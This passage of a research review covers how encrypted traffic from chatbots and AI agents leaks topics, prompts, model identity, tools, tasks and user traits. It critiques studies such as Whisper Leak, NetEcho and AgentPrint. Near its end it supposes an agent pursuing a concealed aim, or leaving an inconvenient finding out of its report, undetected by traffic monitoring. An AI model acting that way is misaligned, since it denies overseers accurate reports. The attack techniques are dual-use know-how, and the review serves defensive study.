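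Speculative decoding also affects packet sizes, since tokens accepted together often travel together. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used this to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. Across four versions of the technique, accuracy ranged from 78% to 100% when the models chose their words with little randomness, and from 24% to almost 100% when they chose more freely. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. However, the observer had trained on the same 50 questions. When it trained on questions about common diseases instead, it recovered the user's disease or symptoms in 20% to 40% of cases, which is still well above chance and probably closer to what an eavesdropper could expect. Padding every token to the same size, the usual remedy for leaks of token length, still left accuracy above 50%, because packets held different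 numbers of tokens.

Whether a service has this leak depends on how the company runs its models. In 2025, Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried to identify which of ten topics a conversation was about using only the number of tokens that arrived together. For DeepSeek's chatbot, whose model predicts several tokens at a time, they identified the topic correctly in 73% of medical conversations and 55% of legal ones. For GPT-4o's API, they were right in 11% and 10%, no better than guessing.

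### Prompts the service has seen before

Caching leaks information to a different kind of observer. A model has to process the prompt before it writes anything, and many services save the intermediate results. If a new prompt begins with the same text as a saved one, the service reuses those results for the shared text. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first token of the reply then arrives sooner.

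If all customers share one cache, any of them can exploit this without seeing anyone else's traffic. A customer sends a guess at what somebody else has asked, and an unusually quick reply suggests that the guess matches the beginning of a recent prompt. The method can only confirm guesses, so it works best on prompts that follow a known form with a few private details filled in. As with other timing methods, server load also affects reply times, so one quick reply is weak evidence.

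*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used statistical audits to test real services for this, and found caches shared across users at seven API providers, including OpenAI. Most providers now keep a separate cache for each account or organisation, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026). That protects customers only if they have their own accounts with the provider. *CacheProbe* investigates OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests from many customers to many providers. If OpenRouter forwards these requests under shared credentials, a provider may treat all those customers as one organisation and let them share a cache.

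### Whisper Leak: finding one topic among many

The experiments with two subjects or 50 questions did not show whether an observer could pick out a sensitive conversation from ordinary traffic. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested this in the Whisper Leak experiment. Their target topic was the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. To represent ordinary traffic, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They added stray spaces to the questions so that caching would not distort the results. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of training and used them for the test.

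A classifier gives each conversation a score and flags those above a threshold set by its user. Raising the threshold gives higher precision but lower recall. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 100%, and guessing would have achieved about 50% in this experiment.

McDonald and Bar Or write that their classifiers scored above 98% at separating the target from the background for 17 of the 28 models, but their detailed results list 13 models at 98% or above and 17 above 97%. For most of these models, packet sizes alone were enough to reach such scores. For Mistral Large, the best classifier scored 100% with sizes and 64% with times. The leak was weaker on Google's Gemini models, at 82% to 84%, and on Amazon's Nova models, at 71% and 78%. The Gemini models sent many tokens together, and for them timing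 was at least as informative as size.

Conversations about money laundering are rare in real traffic, so the researchers also estimated performance with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one. For 17 models, they projected a precision of 100% at a recall of 5% to 20%. An observer would miss at least four in five of the target conversations, but every alarm would be correct. Microsoft gave the example of a government agency or internet provider that monitors a popular chatbot and could reliably identify people who ask about a forbidden subject.

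Nobody ran the classifiers on traffic with that mixture. The researchers measured recall and the false-positive rate on their own test set and calculated the rest. If r is the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = r ÷ (r + 10,000 × f)

The formula multiplies f by 10,000, so the result is extremely sensitive to it. The published percentages fit a test set with about 2,340 background conversations, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among 2,340 makes f about 0.00043, and at a recall of 50% the formula then gives a precision of 10.5%. McDonald and Bar Or report this same figure for four of the models at that recall. With no false alarms, precision would be 100%.

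A test of this size therefore cannot establish a precision of 100%. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of one in 2,000 would still have about a 30% chance of raising no false alarms in 2,340 background conversations, but at a recall of 20% its precision on the 10,000-to-1 mixture would be only about 4%. Luck is unlikely to explain the results for all 17 models, even though they shared the same background questions, so the true rates are probably very low for many of them, but the experiment can't show how low. McDonald and Bar Or state that the precision figures are projections and that actual traffic could give different results, as does Microsoft.

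The random Quora questions used as background cover subjects such as rainbows, infatuation and programming courses, and few resemble a question about the law on financial crime. A classifier might do well by recognising legal questions in general, and so raise many false alarms among people asking about tax or inheritance. The experiment also covered only one topic and single questions. A real observer might do better with longer conversations, several conversations from the same user, or more training data. In an extended test on GPT-4o, accuracy kept rising with more training data.

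All the traffic dates from before the companies responded. By November 2025, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed protections, while some other providers had declined to do so or had not replied.

### NetEcho: recovering prompts and replies

NetEcho, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues presented in October 2025, aims to recover the text of both the user's prompt and the model's reply. The prompt is harder to recover because it usually goes out as a single message rather than a stream, so NetEcho infers it from the reply.

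The researchers first act as ordinary users of the same application. They send it thousands of questions and store each conversation with its traffic. Given a stranger's traffic, their system finds stored conversations with similar traffic. A language model uses these as examples to write a reply that fits the observed packets, and a second model then guesses the prompt. The system can check its guesses by sending them to the application and comparing the resulting traffic with the stranger's.

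The researchers described seven common ways of deploying a language model and found six open to attack. The exception was the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves, which combined several tokens in each packet and padded the result. The other six included DeepSeek's chatbot, the major companies' APIs, and chatbots that other firms build on those APIs. Protecting an API did not protect the chatbots built on it, because a firm's own software could send the reply to the user one token at a time.

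They tested the six on medical questionnaires and legal clauses, and reported recovering 65% of replies and 80% of prompts in the medical data, and 80% of replies and 55% of prompts in the legal data. These are similarity scores and not shares of conversations recovered in full. Each is an average of three measures, which compare characters, words and meaning. The stored conversations that NetEcho looked up already resembled the victim's to some degree, so the gain from the later steps is smaller than the final scores suggest. Averaged over the six deployments, with 1 as a perfect match, the published scores come to:

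| Text | Stored conversations | NetEcho's final version |
|---|---|---|
| Medical replies | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Medical prompts | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Legal replies | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Legal prompts | 0.42 | 0.53 |

The medical prompts all followed one template and were much alike, so a score of 0.83 doesn't show that NetEcho got the patient's symptoms right. The gain on legal replies is more impressive, but it depended on the deployment. On a chatbot built on GPT, where each token arrived separately, the average rose from 0.63 to 0.87. On GPT-4o's API, which grouped tokens, it rose only to 0.64.

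Zhang, Wu and colleagues also report a success rate of 95%, where success means an average similarity of at least 50% across prompt and reply. The stored conversations already passed that mark on average, according to the scores in the table. However, NetEcho selected those conversations by their traffic, so their scores also reflect leakage. Identifying the right topic accounts for much of the similarity. With ten topics, the system identified the right one 73% to 98% of the time, depending on the deployment and the kind of data.

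That accuracy depends on strong assumptions. The observer must know which application and model the victim is using, have access to the same application, and have stored conversations of the same kind. The main tests drew the victims' questions from the same collections as the stored conversations. A larger test with 100 legal topics, some of them rare, came closer to real conditions. Topic accuracy was 92% on the chatbot and 80% on the API, and recovery was somewhat worse for the most unusual questions. Collecting the 80,000 examples for this test cost $1,000. The main experiments needed only $55 in fees and a few hundred hours of processor time for 1,200 conversations, so money is not much of an obstacle for someone interested in one specialised application.

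Published accounts differ on how many APIs were still exposed by then. Zhang, Wu and colleagues knew of no provider except Cloudflare that claimed to pad its API traffic, but McDonald and Bar Or report that OpenAI added random filler to streamed replies in August 2025. NetEcho's results for OpenAI's API may therefore date from before that change.

### When software reads the stream

None of these experiments involved an agent at work, and agents differ from chatbots in ways that could make their streams easier or harder to interpret.

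An agent may not need to stream the model's reply. Services send replies token by token because people dislike waiting, but software usually can't run a command until it has the whole command. If the agent requests the reply in one piece, an observer can see only the total size and the delay, not the sequence of token sizes and the gaps between tokens. Many agents show their text to a user as they work, though, so they have the same reason to stream as a chatbot.

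The observer's position on the network also matters. An observer between a local agent and its model sees each model call as a separate exchange with an API. In the NetEcho tests, grouped tokens made recovery from API traffic harder. An observer between a user and a hosted agent sees only the traffic carrying what the agent's maker chooses to display, which may arrive one token at a time.

An agent's replies also differ from a chatbot's because many are short instructions to use a tool, written in a fixed format. Weiss and colleagues had most success with stock phrases and rigid structures such as lists, which suggests that an observer might learn to recognise the format of a tool call. The private part of the call, such as a file name or search query, is harder to guess because it is much less predictable and a short instruction gives little context. In the case of the woman asking about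 lithium, an observer might be able to tell that the model had requested a web search, but not what it was searching for.

On the other hand, a single run can contain dozens of model calls, and an observer can combine evidence from all of them. In Carlini and Nasr's tests on open-source models, accuracy rose considerably as the conversation went on. Those conversations stayed on one subject, though, while an agent may read medical pages in one step and write code in the next. Some agents also send different steps to different models. Pouryousef and colleagues found in 2026 that the kind of prompt affected the timing of one model's encrypted replies, but also that timing differed between models given the same prompt. An observer could therefore mistake a change of model for a change of subject.

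By contrast, an observer can probably learn little about an agent from caching. Each request in a run usually repeats the text of the previous one and adds the latest result, so most requests will begin with text the service has already processed. Replies should therefore start quickly whatever the agent is doing.

Streams could matter more for predicting what an agent will do. An instruction to use a tool crosses the network before the agent carries it out, and if the model first writes out a list of steps, the stream contains the plan before any action reveals it. But inferring a plan from packet sizes would require recovering far more detail than identifying the topic of a conversation, and these methods make most of their mistakes on the details.

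## Recognising an agent's tools and tasks from encrypted traffic

ChatGPT groups and pads tokens, which protected its conversations from NetEcho, but this does not change the order in which an agent uses its tools or how long each tool takes. Zhang and colleagues tested AgentPrint, their system for recognising agents from traffic, on agents that run inside ChatGPT. AgentPrint usually identified both the agent and its task.

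### Why agents are easier to recognise than chatbots

A chatbot usually answers a question with one stream of text. An observer who wants to learn more than the length of the reply has to rely on small differences in packet size and timing within that stream. An agent's run contains several kinds of activity, which differ from one another much more.

The six cases that Zhang and colleagues recorded, from web search to plain conversation, differed in the order of their steps, the speed of their tools and the size of their results. Two cases involved a call to an outside service, but only the diagram service left a long gap in the traffic, so an observer could guess fairly well which one the agent had called. This guess would be less reliable if a tool's speed varied between uses. The user's browser may also load material from another company's server after the reply has ended, which shows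 the observer another destination.

Other software can be more exposed than agents, however. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, compared the traffic of cooperating agents with that of microservices, the small programs that call one another to run a large online service. With nine classes in each case, the same method correctly classified 92% of the microservice traces and 66% of the agent traces, compared with 11% by chance. A likely reason is that microservices follow fixed code, while a language model chooses its steps as it goes and may handle the same task differently each time.

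### Which tool and which agent

The agents in the AgentPrint experiments were GPTs, specialised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build by adding instructions, files and tools. Users had created more than 755,000 GPTs by October 2024. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 of the most popular that used at least one special capability, and prepared 150 prompts for each. An automated browser entered the prompts while another program recorded the encrypted traffic. To make the test harder, the researchers gave agents with similar functions the same prompts.

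They first trained a classifier to recognise five behaviours: calling an outside service, analysing documents, producing an image, directing the user to another site, and replying in plain text. The main text gives an average F1 of 0.924 across the five, but the appendix gives 0.889 for what appears to be the same test. Many of the errors involved directing the user to another site, which the classifier confused with plain text 17 times and mistook for a call to an outside service 11 times.

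The five behaviours excluded web browsing because it so often occurred with the others. This made the labels cleaner, but an observer of a real agent can't exclude runs that mix several tools. An agent that searches the web, calls an outside service and then draws a picture fits several labels at once, and the published score does not measure how well a classifier would identify each behaviour in such a run.

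The researchers then asked which of the 50 agents had produced each trace. They ran the test with and without unfamiliar agents, and with two views of the traffic. One included only the exchange between the browser and ChatGPT, and the other included everything the browser sent and received during the conversation. The average F1 scores were as follows:

| Traffic the observer could use | Only the 50 known agents | Unfamiliar agents added |
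|---|---|---|
| Exchange with ChatGPT | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| All the browser's traffic | 0.866 | 0.848 |

Random guessing among 50 agents would be right 2% of the time. The additional traffic helped because some agents sent users to characteristic outside sites. The classifier most easily identified agents that ran code, generated images or relied on an unusual outside service. It often confused general-purpose agents that mostly wrote text.

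The small loss in the open-world test may understate the loss an observer would see in practice, where a much larger share of traffic would come from unfamiliar agents. The collection contained 7,311 traces from the 50 known agents and 428 from 166 unfamiliar ones, so only about one trace in 18 came from an unfamiliar agent. The 50 known agents received two-thirds of all visits to the 500 most popular GPTs, so even within that group a third of visits went to other agents. The classifier would therefore have more chances to mistake an unfamiliar agent for one on the observer's list.

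Zhang and colleagues also discarded conversations that used no tool and produced less than 500 characters of text. They assumed the user was talking to one agent at a time, that the observer could tell when the conversation began, and that the agent's traffic did not mix with other browsing. Their scores therefore measure how recognisable a specialised agent is when it is doing its intended job and little else is using the connection.

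### From a person's agents to their occupation

An observer who can identify agents can also record which ones a person uses over time. Zhang and colleagues investigated whether this record would reveal the person's occupation. They used O*NET, a US government database that divides 923 occupations into detailed work activities, and had a language model judge which activities each agent could help with. If an agent mostly helps with activities typical of medical work, using it counts as evidence of a medical occupation. The method adds up the evidence from all of a person's agents, giving most weight to those the person uses most, and ranks broad occupational groups such as managers, teachers and medical workers.

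Language models also simulated the first set of test users. One model described a working day in a given occupation, and another chose five agents that would be useful that day. The researchers created 3,306 of these users in the 551 occupations where language models could help with the largest share of the work. The method's top three predictions included the correct group for 73.9% of these users. The figure fell to 58.9% when the researchers included all 923 occupations.

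They then recruited 49 people who had used language models before. The participants selected the agents they would probably use at work from a list of 55 and ranked their top five. The researchers added errors to these stated preferences at the rate at which AgentPrint misidentifies agents, but did not record any traffic from the participants. Using this data, the method placed the correct group among its top three guesses in 69.1% of cases.

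The result for real people is weaker than it seems, because a few groups dominated the sample. Managers, technologists, and clerical and service workers made up 33 of the 49 participants, so always naming those three groups would have been right 67.3% of the time, almost as often as the method. Among the simulated users, always naming the three most common groups would have been right 51.7% of the time, well below the method's 73.9%. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the method, because it had no information about how common each group was.

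The method's first guesses are better evidence that a person's choice of agents reveals something about their work. They were correct for 46.3% of the participants, whereas guessing "manager" every time would have been correct for 26.5%. Accuracy also rose as the observer saw more of a person's agents. It varied greatly between occupations. Among the simulated users, the first guess was correct for more than 80% of managers and medical workers but for none of the legal workers, and few of the available agents suited legal work.

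The evidence for other personal details is a language model's judgments about 12,432 GPTs. By those judgments, using the agent pointed to a specific occupation in 3,184 cases and to a broader kind of work in 6,817. Only 456 agents indicated anything about a user's health, and only 110 about their politics. Those few could still be enough for an observer watching for them specifically.

Even when an observer identifies an agent correctly, there can be more than one explanation for why someone is using it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that use of a diagnosis agent could reveal that somebody is a doctor, and elsewhere that it could reveal an illness. Both guesses are reasonable, and there is no obvious way to choose between them from the traffic of a single conversation.

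### Which language model is answering

An agent's traffic also depends on the language model behind it. In *LLMs Have Rhythm* (2025), Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues had six small models repeat the same text on the same graphics processor, to rule out differences caused by the words or the hardware. Each model still produced its tokens with its own timing pattern. They then trained classifiers on the traffic of 16 small models and 10 commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and report that accuracy remained high across different networks and through a virtual private network.

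The method was proposed to let customers check whether a reseller was supplying the model it advertised. An eavesdropper could use the same evidence to identify an agent's model. Both would have to keep the classifier up to date, because a timing fingerprint can suddenly stop working, as Carlini and Nasr's did for GPT-3.5.

The largest test of this kind is the benchmark that Pouryousef and colleagues published in September 2026. It covers three problems: identifying the model, the kind of prompt, and the task of a team of agents. The abstract gives higher accuracies than the detailed results and does not specify which set-up produced them.

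| What the classifier had to identify | Chance | Abstract | Detailed results | Set-up behind the detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 models | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% | One reply per prompt from each model, tested on new prompts |
| One of 6 kinds of prompt | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% | Replies only, with a separate classifier for each model, tested on new prompts |
| One of 10 kinds of team task | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% and 86.0% | All traffic between the agents and the model, for two ways of organising the team |

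The figures in the detailed results are safer to use than the abstract's, because the reader can see how the researchers obtained them. However, *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, quotes the abstract's figure of 97.7%.

Identifying the model was the easiest of the three problems. Accuracy was 98.5% with five candidate models and 92.2% with twenty. Rewording the prompts or changing the randomness of the models' output reduced accuracy, but it stayed far above chance.

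The classifier recognised more than a model's basic design. Two of the models shared an underlying network, Qwen3-14B, and differed only in their later training, yet the classifier correctly identified 100% of one model's traces and 96.7% of the other's. It most often confused two models with different designs. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the fingerprint reflects the whole deployed system, including the model's training, its writing habits and the software that sends its replies.

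### How much information the traffic contains

A better classifier might extract more from the same traffic, so Pouryousef and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the traffic and the model's identity. With ten equally likely models, the observer starts with log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of uncertainty. The sizes of the bursts in a reply provided an estimated 3.02 bits, and the gaps between packets provided 1.68.

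Fano's inequality converts such estimates into a limit on accuracy. If M is the model, X the traffic and e the share of wrong guesses, then

H(M | X) ≤ h(e) + e · log₂ 9

Here h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a guess is wrong, and 9 is the number of other models that could be the right answer after a wrong guess. Burst sizes leave 0.30 bits of uncertainty, so by the inequality e must be at least about 3%, and no classifier could exceed about 97% accuracy from burst sizes alone. The researchers' classifier achieved 86.9%. For the gaps between packets, the limit is about 74%, and their classifier achieved 59.4%. The accuracy of these limits depends on the estimates behind them, which treat different measurements as independent to simplify the calculation.

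Pouryousef and colleagues argue that the leak is a property of the traffic and will persist, whatever classifier an observer uses, until the traffic changes. That is correct for the traffic they recorded, but one of their findings suggests that other installations could leak less. The smallest burst in a reply was nearly the same size every time for a given model, and that size took eight different values across the ten models. If it never varied within a model, it alone would supply at least 2.8 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of the ten models.

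The researchers suggest that this number may come from records that the serving software adds to each reply. If so, much of what identifies a model in these experiments has little to do with its reasoning or writing. They hosted all the models themselves, and the models were small by commercial standards, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. If a company ran the same models with different software, the sizes could differ, and an observer would then need to collect new examples from that company.

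### What kind of request the model is answering

Knowing the model helps an observer identify the type of prompt, because Pouryousef and colleagues trained a separate prompt classifier for each model. Their prompts fell into six categories, including code generation and mathematical reasoning. Median encrypted sizes ranged from 78 to 1,388 bytes across the categories, so classifiers using only the size and timing of the request reached 51.7% accuracy. A classifier that relies on prompt length would misclassify a short prompt from a category whose prompts are usually long.

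The researchers therefore removed the request and used only the reply, and accuracy rose to 67.4%. Using both gave 65.1%. Different kinds of request evidently lead to replies with different structures and rhythms. The classifier most often confused code generation with mathematical reasoning, since both produce long, structured answers that arrive at a similar pace.

An observer might therefore be able to tell when an agent's model is writing code rather than answering a factual question, but would learn much less about what the code is for. Classifiers had similar trouble in Li and colleagues' tests on agents. They confused kinds of work that produced similar traffic and often failed to recognise rare or closely related steps.

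### The task of a team of agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, for example by having one plan the work, another carry it out and a third review it. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded the traffic between such teams and their language model for ten kinds of task. The teams were organised either as stars, where all coordination went through a central agent, or as graphs, where the agents dealt with one another directly. Given all the available measurements, a classifier identified the kind of task with 86.0% accuracy for stars and 85.3% for graphs.

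To find out how much of the accuracy came from the pattern of work alone, the researchers removed every measurement of packet size, burst size and total volume, leaving only the timing, direction and sequence of the traffic. Accuracy fell to 54.0% for graphs and 58.7% for stars. Both results are still more than five times chance, so the pattern does reveal something about the team's task. But many tasks followed the same routine of planning, doing and reviewing, and they were difficult to tell apart without the sizes.

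An observer who saw only one agent's traffic reached 66.5% accuracy with graphs and 78.0% with stars, and one who saw four agents came close to the accuracy for the full team. One agent's traffic with sizes included was thus more informative than the whole team's traffic without them.

Changing how the team was organised lowered accuracy more. A classifier trained on one arrangement was 83.0% accurate on other runs with that arrangement and 52.0% accurate on runs with the other arrangement. It had evidently learned the team's pattern of communication along with the task. An observer might reduce this loss by training on both arrangements, but companies organise their agents in many ways, and an outsider may not know which one a company uses.

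The conditions of the experiment also favoured the observer. The researchers captured the team traffic on one machine, with a single small model serving the agents, so neither internet delays nor differences between models or companies obscured the differences between tasks. It would be much harder to identify tasks at a company whose staff run dozens of agents at once, all calling the same service, because an observer would first have to separate the runs. The benchmark doesn't measure how far accuracy would fall there.

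### Recognising a familiar workflow

Dangol tested teams of agents under conditions closer to real use. The agents were official sample programs for A2A, an open standard that lets agents from different makers delegate tasks to one another, and ran on commercial models from OpenAI and Google. Dangol built nine classes of workflow in three versions, each with a different combination of agents. A classifier that used the traffic's sizes, times and directions, along with the opaque identifiers of the parties, recognised the correct class in 67% of 270 runs, compared with 11% by chance.

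The observer's accuracy was 37% after the first 30% of a workflow and 67% after 40%, which matched its accuracy on the full workflow. In that situation, traffic reveals part of a plan, because an observer who recognises a workflow early can predict steps that the agents have not yet taken.

Dangol also showed that such predictions could be valuable. In a closed test, a program watched the encrypted opening of a two-step workflow, guessed which item the agents would bid for next, and tried to bid first. It won essentially every round in which something valuable was at stake, whereas a competitor that couldn't see the traffic would have won about 17%. The opening was easy to recognise by design, because its traffic varied with the kind of workflow, and the program had only a few possibilities to choose from.

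In the same study, Dangol also removed one of the three versions of each workflow from the training data and tested the classifier on the removed versions. Accuracy dropped from 67% to 18%, and the classifier did not recognise a single run in seven of the nine classes. It had learned to recognise particular combinations of agents rather than the tasks themselves.

This kind of traffic analysis works best on routine tasks. A company's agents may run the same few workflows thousands of times, and an observer who has learned their traffic patterns could often identify the current workflow early on. If an agent pursued a concealed aim in a way nobody had recorded, the classifier would have no matching example. A closed-world classifier must still assign one of its existing labels, so it could easily label the run as an ordinary task.

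## What the sites a research agent visits reveal about its question

An observer who can see which sites an agent visits depends less on recordings of earlier runs, because the site names themselves hint at the topic. A visit to a roofing company's site suggests a question about roofs, even to someone who has never recorded an agent's traffic.

Local agents expose the names of the sites they visit because they fetch pages over the user's own connection. Even if the model also runs locally and no outside company receives the question, the internet provider or an employer's firewall can record which sites the agent contacted, in what order and when.

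Research agents make this record unusually long. Jeong and colleagues tested GPT Researcher, an open-source program that splits a question into smaller ones and investigates each. It contacted between 65 and 78 domains per question on average. Their published range is 70 to 140, but the upper end comes from another program, AutoGen, whose records also included advertising and tracking servers. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), which re-created the attack to compare it with a new one, recorded 58 entries per task, or 40 without the advertising and tracking servers.

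### From a list of sites to a question

Jeong and colleagues used 163 questions from three public collections built for testing search engines, in place of real users' questions. They ran agents on the questions, recorded the sites visited, and set aside 20 questions from each collection for the test. To recover a question, they showed a language model, usually GPT-4o, five lists of sites with the question that led to each list, then gave it a new list and asked for the most plausible question.

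One of the five example lists has six entries: the roof-coating maker American WeatherStar, a directory of local roofers, three addresses belonging to the architecture site Architizer, and an unrelated outside service. An observer could infer that somebody wanted to know about roofing materials, and perhaps about coatings in particular. The user had asked what silicone roof coating is, what it is best for, what the alternatives are, and which material would best keep the house cool. The list reveals the subject and much of the purpose, but not the question's wording or the user's interest in silicone and in keeping the house cool.

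In another example, the question was about traditional Swahili dishes and their ingredients. The sites were a magazine about African wildlife, a travel site, a language site and four advertising or notification services. An observer who saw only these sites would probably think the question was about a holiday.

### What "73%" measures

A guess about roof coatings could be useful to an eavesdropper even if it shared few words with the original question. Jeong and colleagues therefore devised the Ontology-aware Behavioral Leakage Scores (OBELS), which measure whether the guessed question would lead an agent to do similar research. GPT-4 first reduces both questions to sets of triplets of the form

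(intent, source type, entity)

The roofing question might become (learn, building material, silicone roof coating), along with a few others. GPT-4 then compares the two sets and gives four scores between 0 and 1:

- Functional equivalence is high if the questions have the same purpose, such as learning, comparing or booking.
- Domain-type equivalence is high if they call for the same kind of source, such as a travel agency or a health database.
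- Semantic equivalence is high if they concern the same things.
- Entity granularity tolerance is high if any difference in detail, such as "Italy" for "Rome and Venice", is minor.

The scoring is lenient. A score of 0.5 means only "somewhat related", and GPT-4 has instructions to be generous with partial matches. If a user asked for a comparison of digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain, and an observer guessed a question about work visas across southern Europe, the guess would count as a success. That is reasonable for judging a loss of privacy, since the observer would have learned that the user may be planning to work abroad, but it doesn't show that the observer can recover the actual question.

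The researchers also had a language model rate, in a single number, whether the guess set the agent the same task. The average scores for GPT Researcher were as follows:

| Collection of questions | Purpose | Kind of source | Subject | Same task overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 2014 | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.415 |
| FedWeb 2013 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.540 | 0.305 |
| Dynamic Domain 2016 | 0.585 | 0.615 | 0.430 | 0.190 |

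According to the paper's abstract, the attack recovers over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" of users' prompts. This matches the first two columns for the first two collections, but the third collection scores well below it. The figure is an average similarity, not the share of questions recovered. The overall ratings are lower, and the best average is 0.415. That is near the top of the 0.1 to 0.4 band, which means only loosely connected. A rating of 0.5 to 0.7 means generally the same topic with important differences.

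The experiment favoured the observer in two ways. The questions were more detailed than many that people type, and the scores in the table come from GPT Researcher's own log of the pages it visited, which leaves out the advertising and tracking servers that appear in real traffic. On the Session questions, AutoGen's noisier records gave a lower score for purpose, 0.565. The noise may not be the main reason, because Browser-Use scored 0.540 with clean records, though it also browsed less widely than GPT Researcher.

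Replacing OpenAI's models with open-source ones inside GPT Researcher barely changed how much an observer could infer from the sites it visited. On the Session questions, the score for inferring purpose fell from 0.770 to 0.735, and the score for kind of source rose from 0.735 to 0.745. Switching to a local model for privacy therefore protects very little against someone who can see which sites the agent visits.

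The attack also needs little preparation. GPT-4o scored 0.665 for purpose with no examples, so most of its success came from general knowledge of what websites are about. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.675 with five examples. AgentPrint, by contrast, needed recorded traffic from every agent it had to recognise.

### Destinations matter more than timing

Jeong and colleagues describe research agents as having a distinct timing pattern, but the timing revealed little about the question. When they added the time of each visit to the list of sites, the score for purpose fell from 0.770 to 0.725 and the overall rating rose from 0.415 to 0.455. With 20 test questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Seeing full page addresses, which encryption normally hides, raised the overall rating to 0.600.

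The language model received the times as text, and a classifier designed for timing might have learned more from them. In *PersonaFingerprint* (2026), an agent browsed the same set of sites as different personas, so destinations couldn't distinguish them, and a classifier tried to tell them apart using packet metadata alone. The study reports that the metadata can reveal how people browse as well as which sites they visit. However, browsing style reveals something about the person but much less about what they wanted to know.

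An observer doesn't need the complete list of sites. The next table shows the scores on the Session questions when the observer saw only part of the list. The site counts are approximate and based on an assumed total of 70.

| Share of sites visible | Number of sites | Purpose | Kind of source | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 |
| 40% | 28 | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.515 |
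| 20% | 14 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.475 |
| 10% | 7 | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.395 |
| 5% | 3 or 4 | 0.530 | 0.455 | 0.335 |
| 2% | 1 or 2 | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.275 |

Fourteen sites were nearly as informative as 70, because an agent that reads widely on one question visits many sites about the same thing. In the last row, an observer who saw only one or two sites, some of them surely uninformative, still scored between 0.275 and 0.41, so a score of 0.5 is less impressive than it would be on a scale where poor guesses score close to zero.

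### Encrypted names, shared servers and VPNs

Encrypted DNS and an encrypted handshake hide a site's name, but not the numeric address of its server. If only one site uses that address, the address identifies the site about as well as the name would. If a content delivery company serves thousands of sites from it, the observer learns very little. Web pages also load material from other servers, and a single unprotected connection to one of them can reveal the visit.

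Ordinary web encryption leaves a site's name readable in the handshake. *SkillWatermark* (2026) therefore overstates its objection to earlier attacks when it describes the name as unavailable under encrypted traffic, but it does identify a real dependency on names. The abstract by Jeong and colleagues describes the observer's evidence as numeric addresses and timings, while the model in their experiments received names. Their scores therefore assume that the observer has already matched addresses to names, and would fall if shared servers made that impossible for most of the sites.

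How far they would fall is hard to predict from the table of partial lists, because it depends on which sites stay visible as well as how many. Suppose the woman who takes lithium uses a local research agent that reads twenty general health sites and the site of a small charity for people with bipolar disorder. If the health sites share delivery servers and the charity has its own, the observer loses the names of the twenty health sites but still sees the charity's, which reveals the most. In another case, the revealing site might be the hidden one.

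With a virtual private network (VPN), the user's internet provider sees a single encrypted connection to the VPN company, and the company sees the connections to the sites. The user has to choose which of the two to trust, much as choosing between a hosted and a local agent means choosing between the agent's maker and the internet provider. Jeong and colleagues also tested decoy questions and narrower browsing, which weakened the attack by an average of 29%.

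### A week of questions

An observer who can link several sessions to the same user may learn about the person as well as the question. Jeong and colleagues tested this with 35 invented people, each described by 32 traits such as age, religion, occupation and political views. They picked five of each person's traits at random and instructed GPT-4o to write three to five questions for each of seven sessions, revealing every chosen trait in at least one question. AutoGen researched the questions, and another language model tried to infer all 32 traits from the sites AutoGen visited.

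The published result of "up to 19 of 32" traits is the best case. It counts a trait if the guess had a similarity to the truth above 0.7. The number was between 6 and 10 for most people after three sessions, and most often between 12 and 14 after seven.

Some of these successes are weak evidence that browsing reveals the trait. Health insurance had the highest score, at 0.98, followed by veteran status at 0.90. Most Americans have health insurance and have never served in the armed forces, so a program that gave those two answers for everyone would probably have scored well without any browsing data. The average reported for the 16 demographic traits is also hard to reconcile with their individual scores. Thirteen of them scored at least 0.66, which would put the average above 0.5 even if the other three scored zero, but the paper gives it as 0.45. The researchers may have calculated the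 two differently.

Comparisons within the experiment are better evidence of a leak. Traits that GPT-4o had deliberately worked into the questions typically scored above 0.7, while the others generally scored lower, though often still above 0.5. Average scores also rose in all four groups of traits as the observer saw more sessions. The sites visited evidently revealed personal information, at least when the questions contained it. It is unknown how often real questions contain such information, and people in a household may share one internet address, which would mix their traits.

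A person's character is harder to infer from a research agent's browsing than from their own, because the agent chooses which sites to visit by following its own searches. For example, an agent looking for a local tax rule can visit a political party's site, leaving a record that suggests an interest the user may not have.

### A user's question and an agent's own aim

The attack works because the question determines most of the visits. Every agent in these experiments was trying to answer the question it had received, and the language model was told to find the question that best explained the whole list. If an agent also had its own aim, the attack would have no way to report it separately. The model would either broaden the guessed question to cover the extra visits or ignore them.

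Guesses about the user's question barely changed when 42 of 70 sites were missing from the list, so one or two unusual additions probably wouldn't change them much either. Because so many of the sites point to the same question, a small departure from it is easy to miss. An agent that left an inconvenient finding out of its report could also visit exactly the same sites as an honest one.

An agent's operator knows the question and can look for visits that the question doesn't explain. The Swahili list shows how hard that could be. The question was about food, but the visible sites were about wildlife, travel and language, even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

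## What websites and tool providers can learn about a visiting agent

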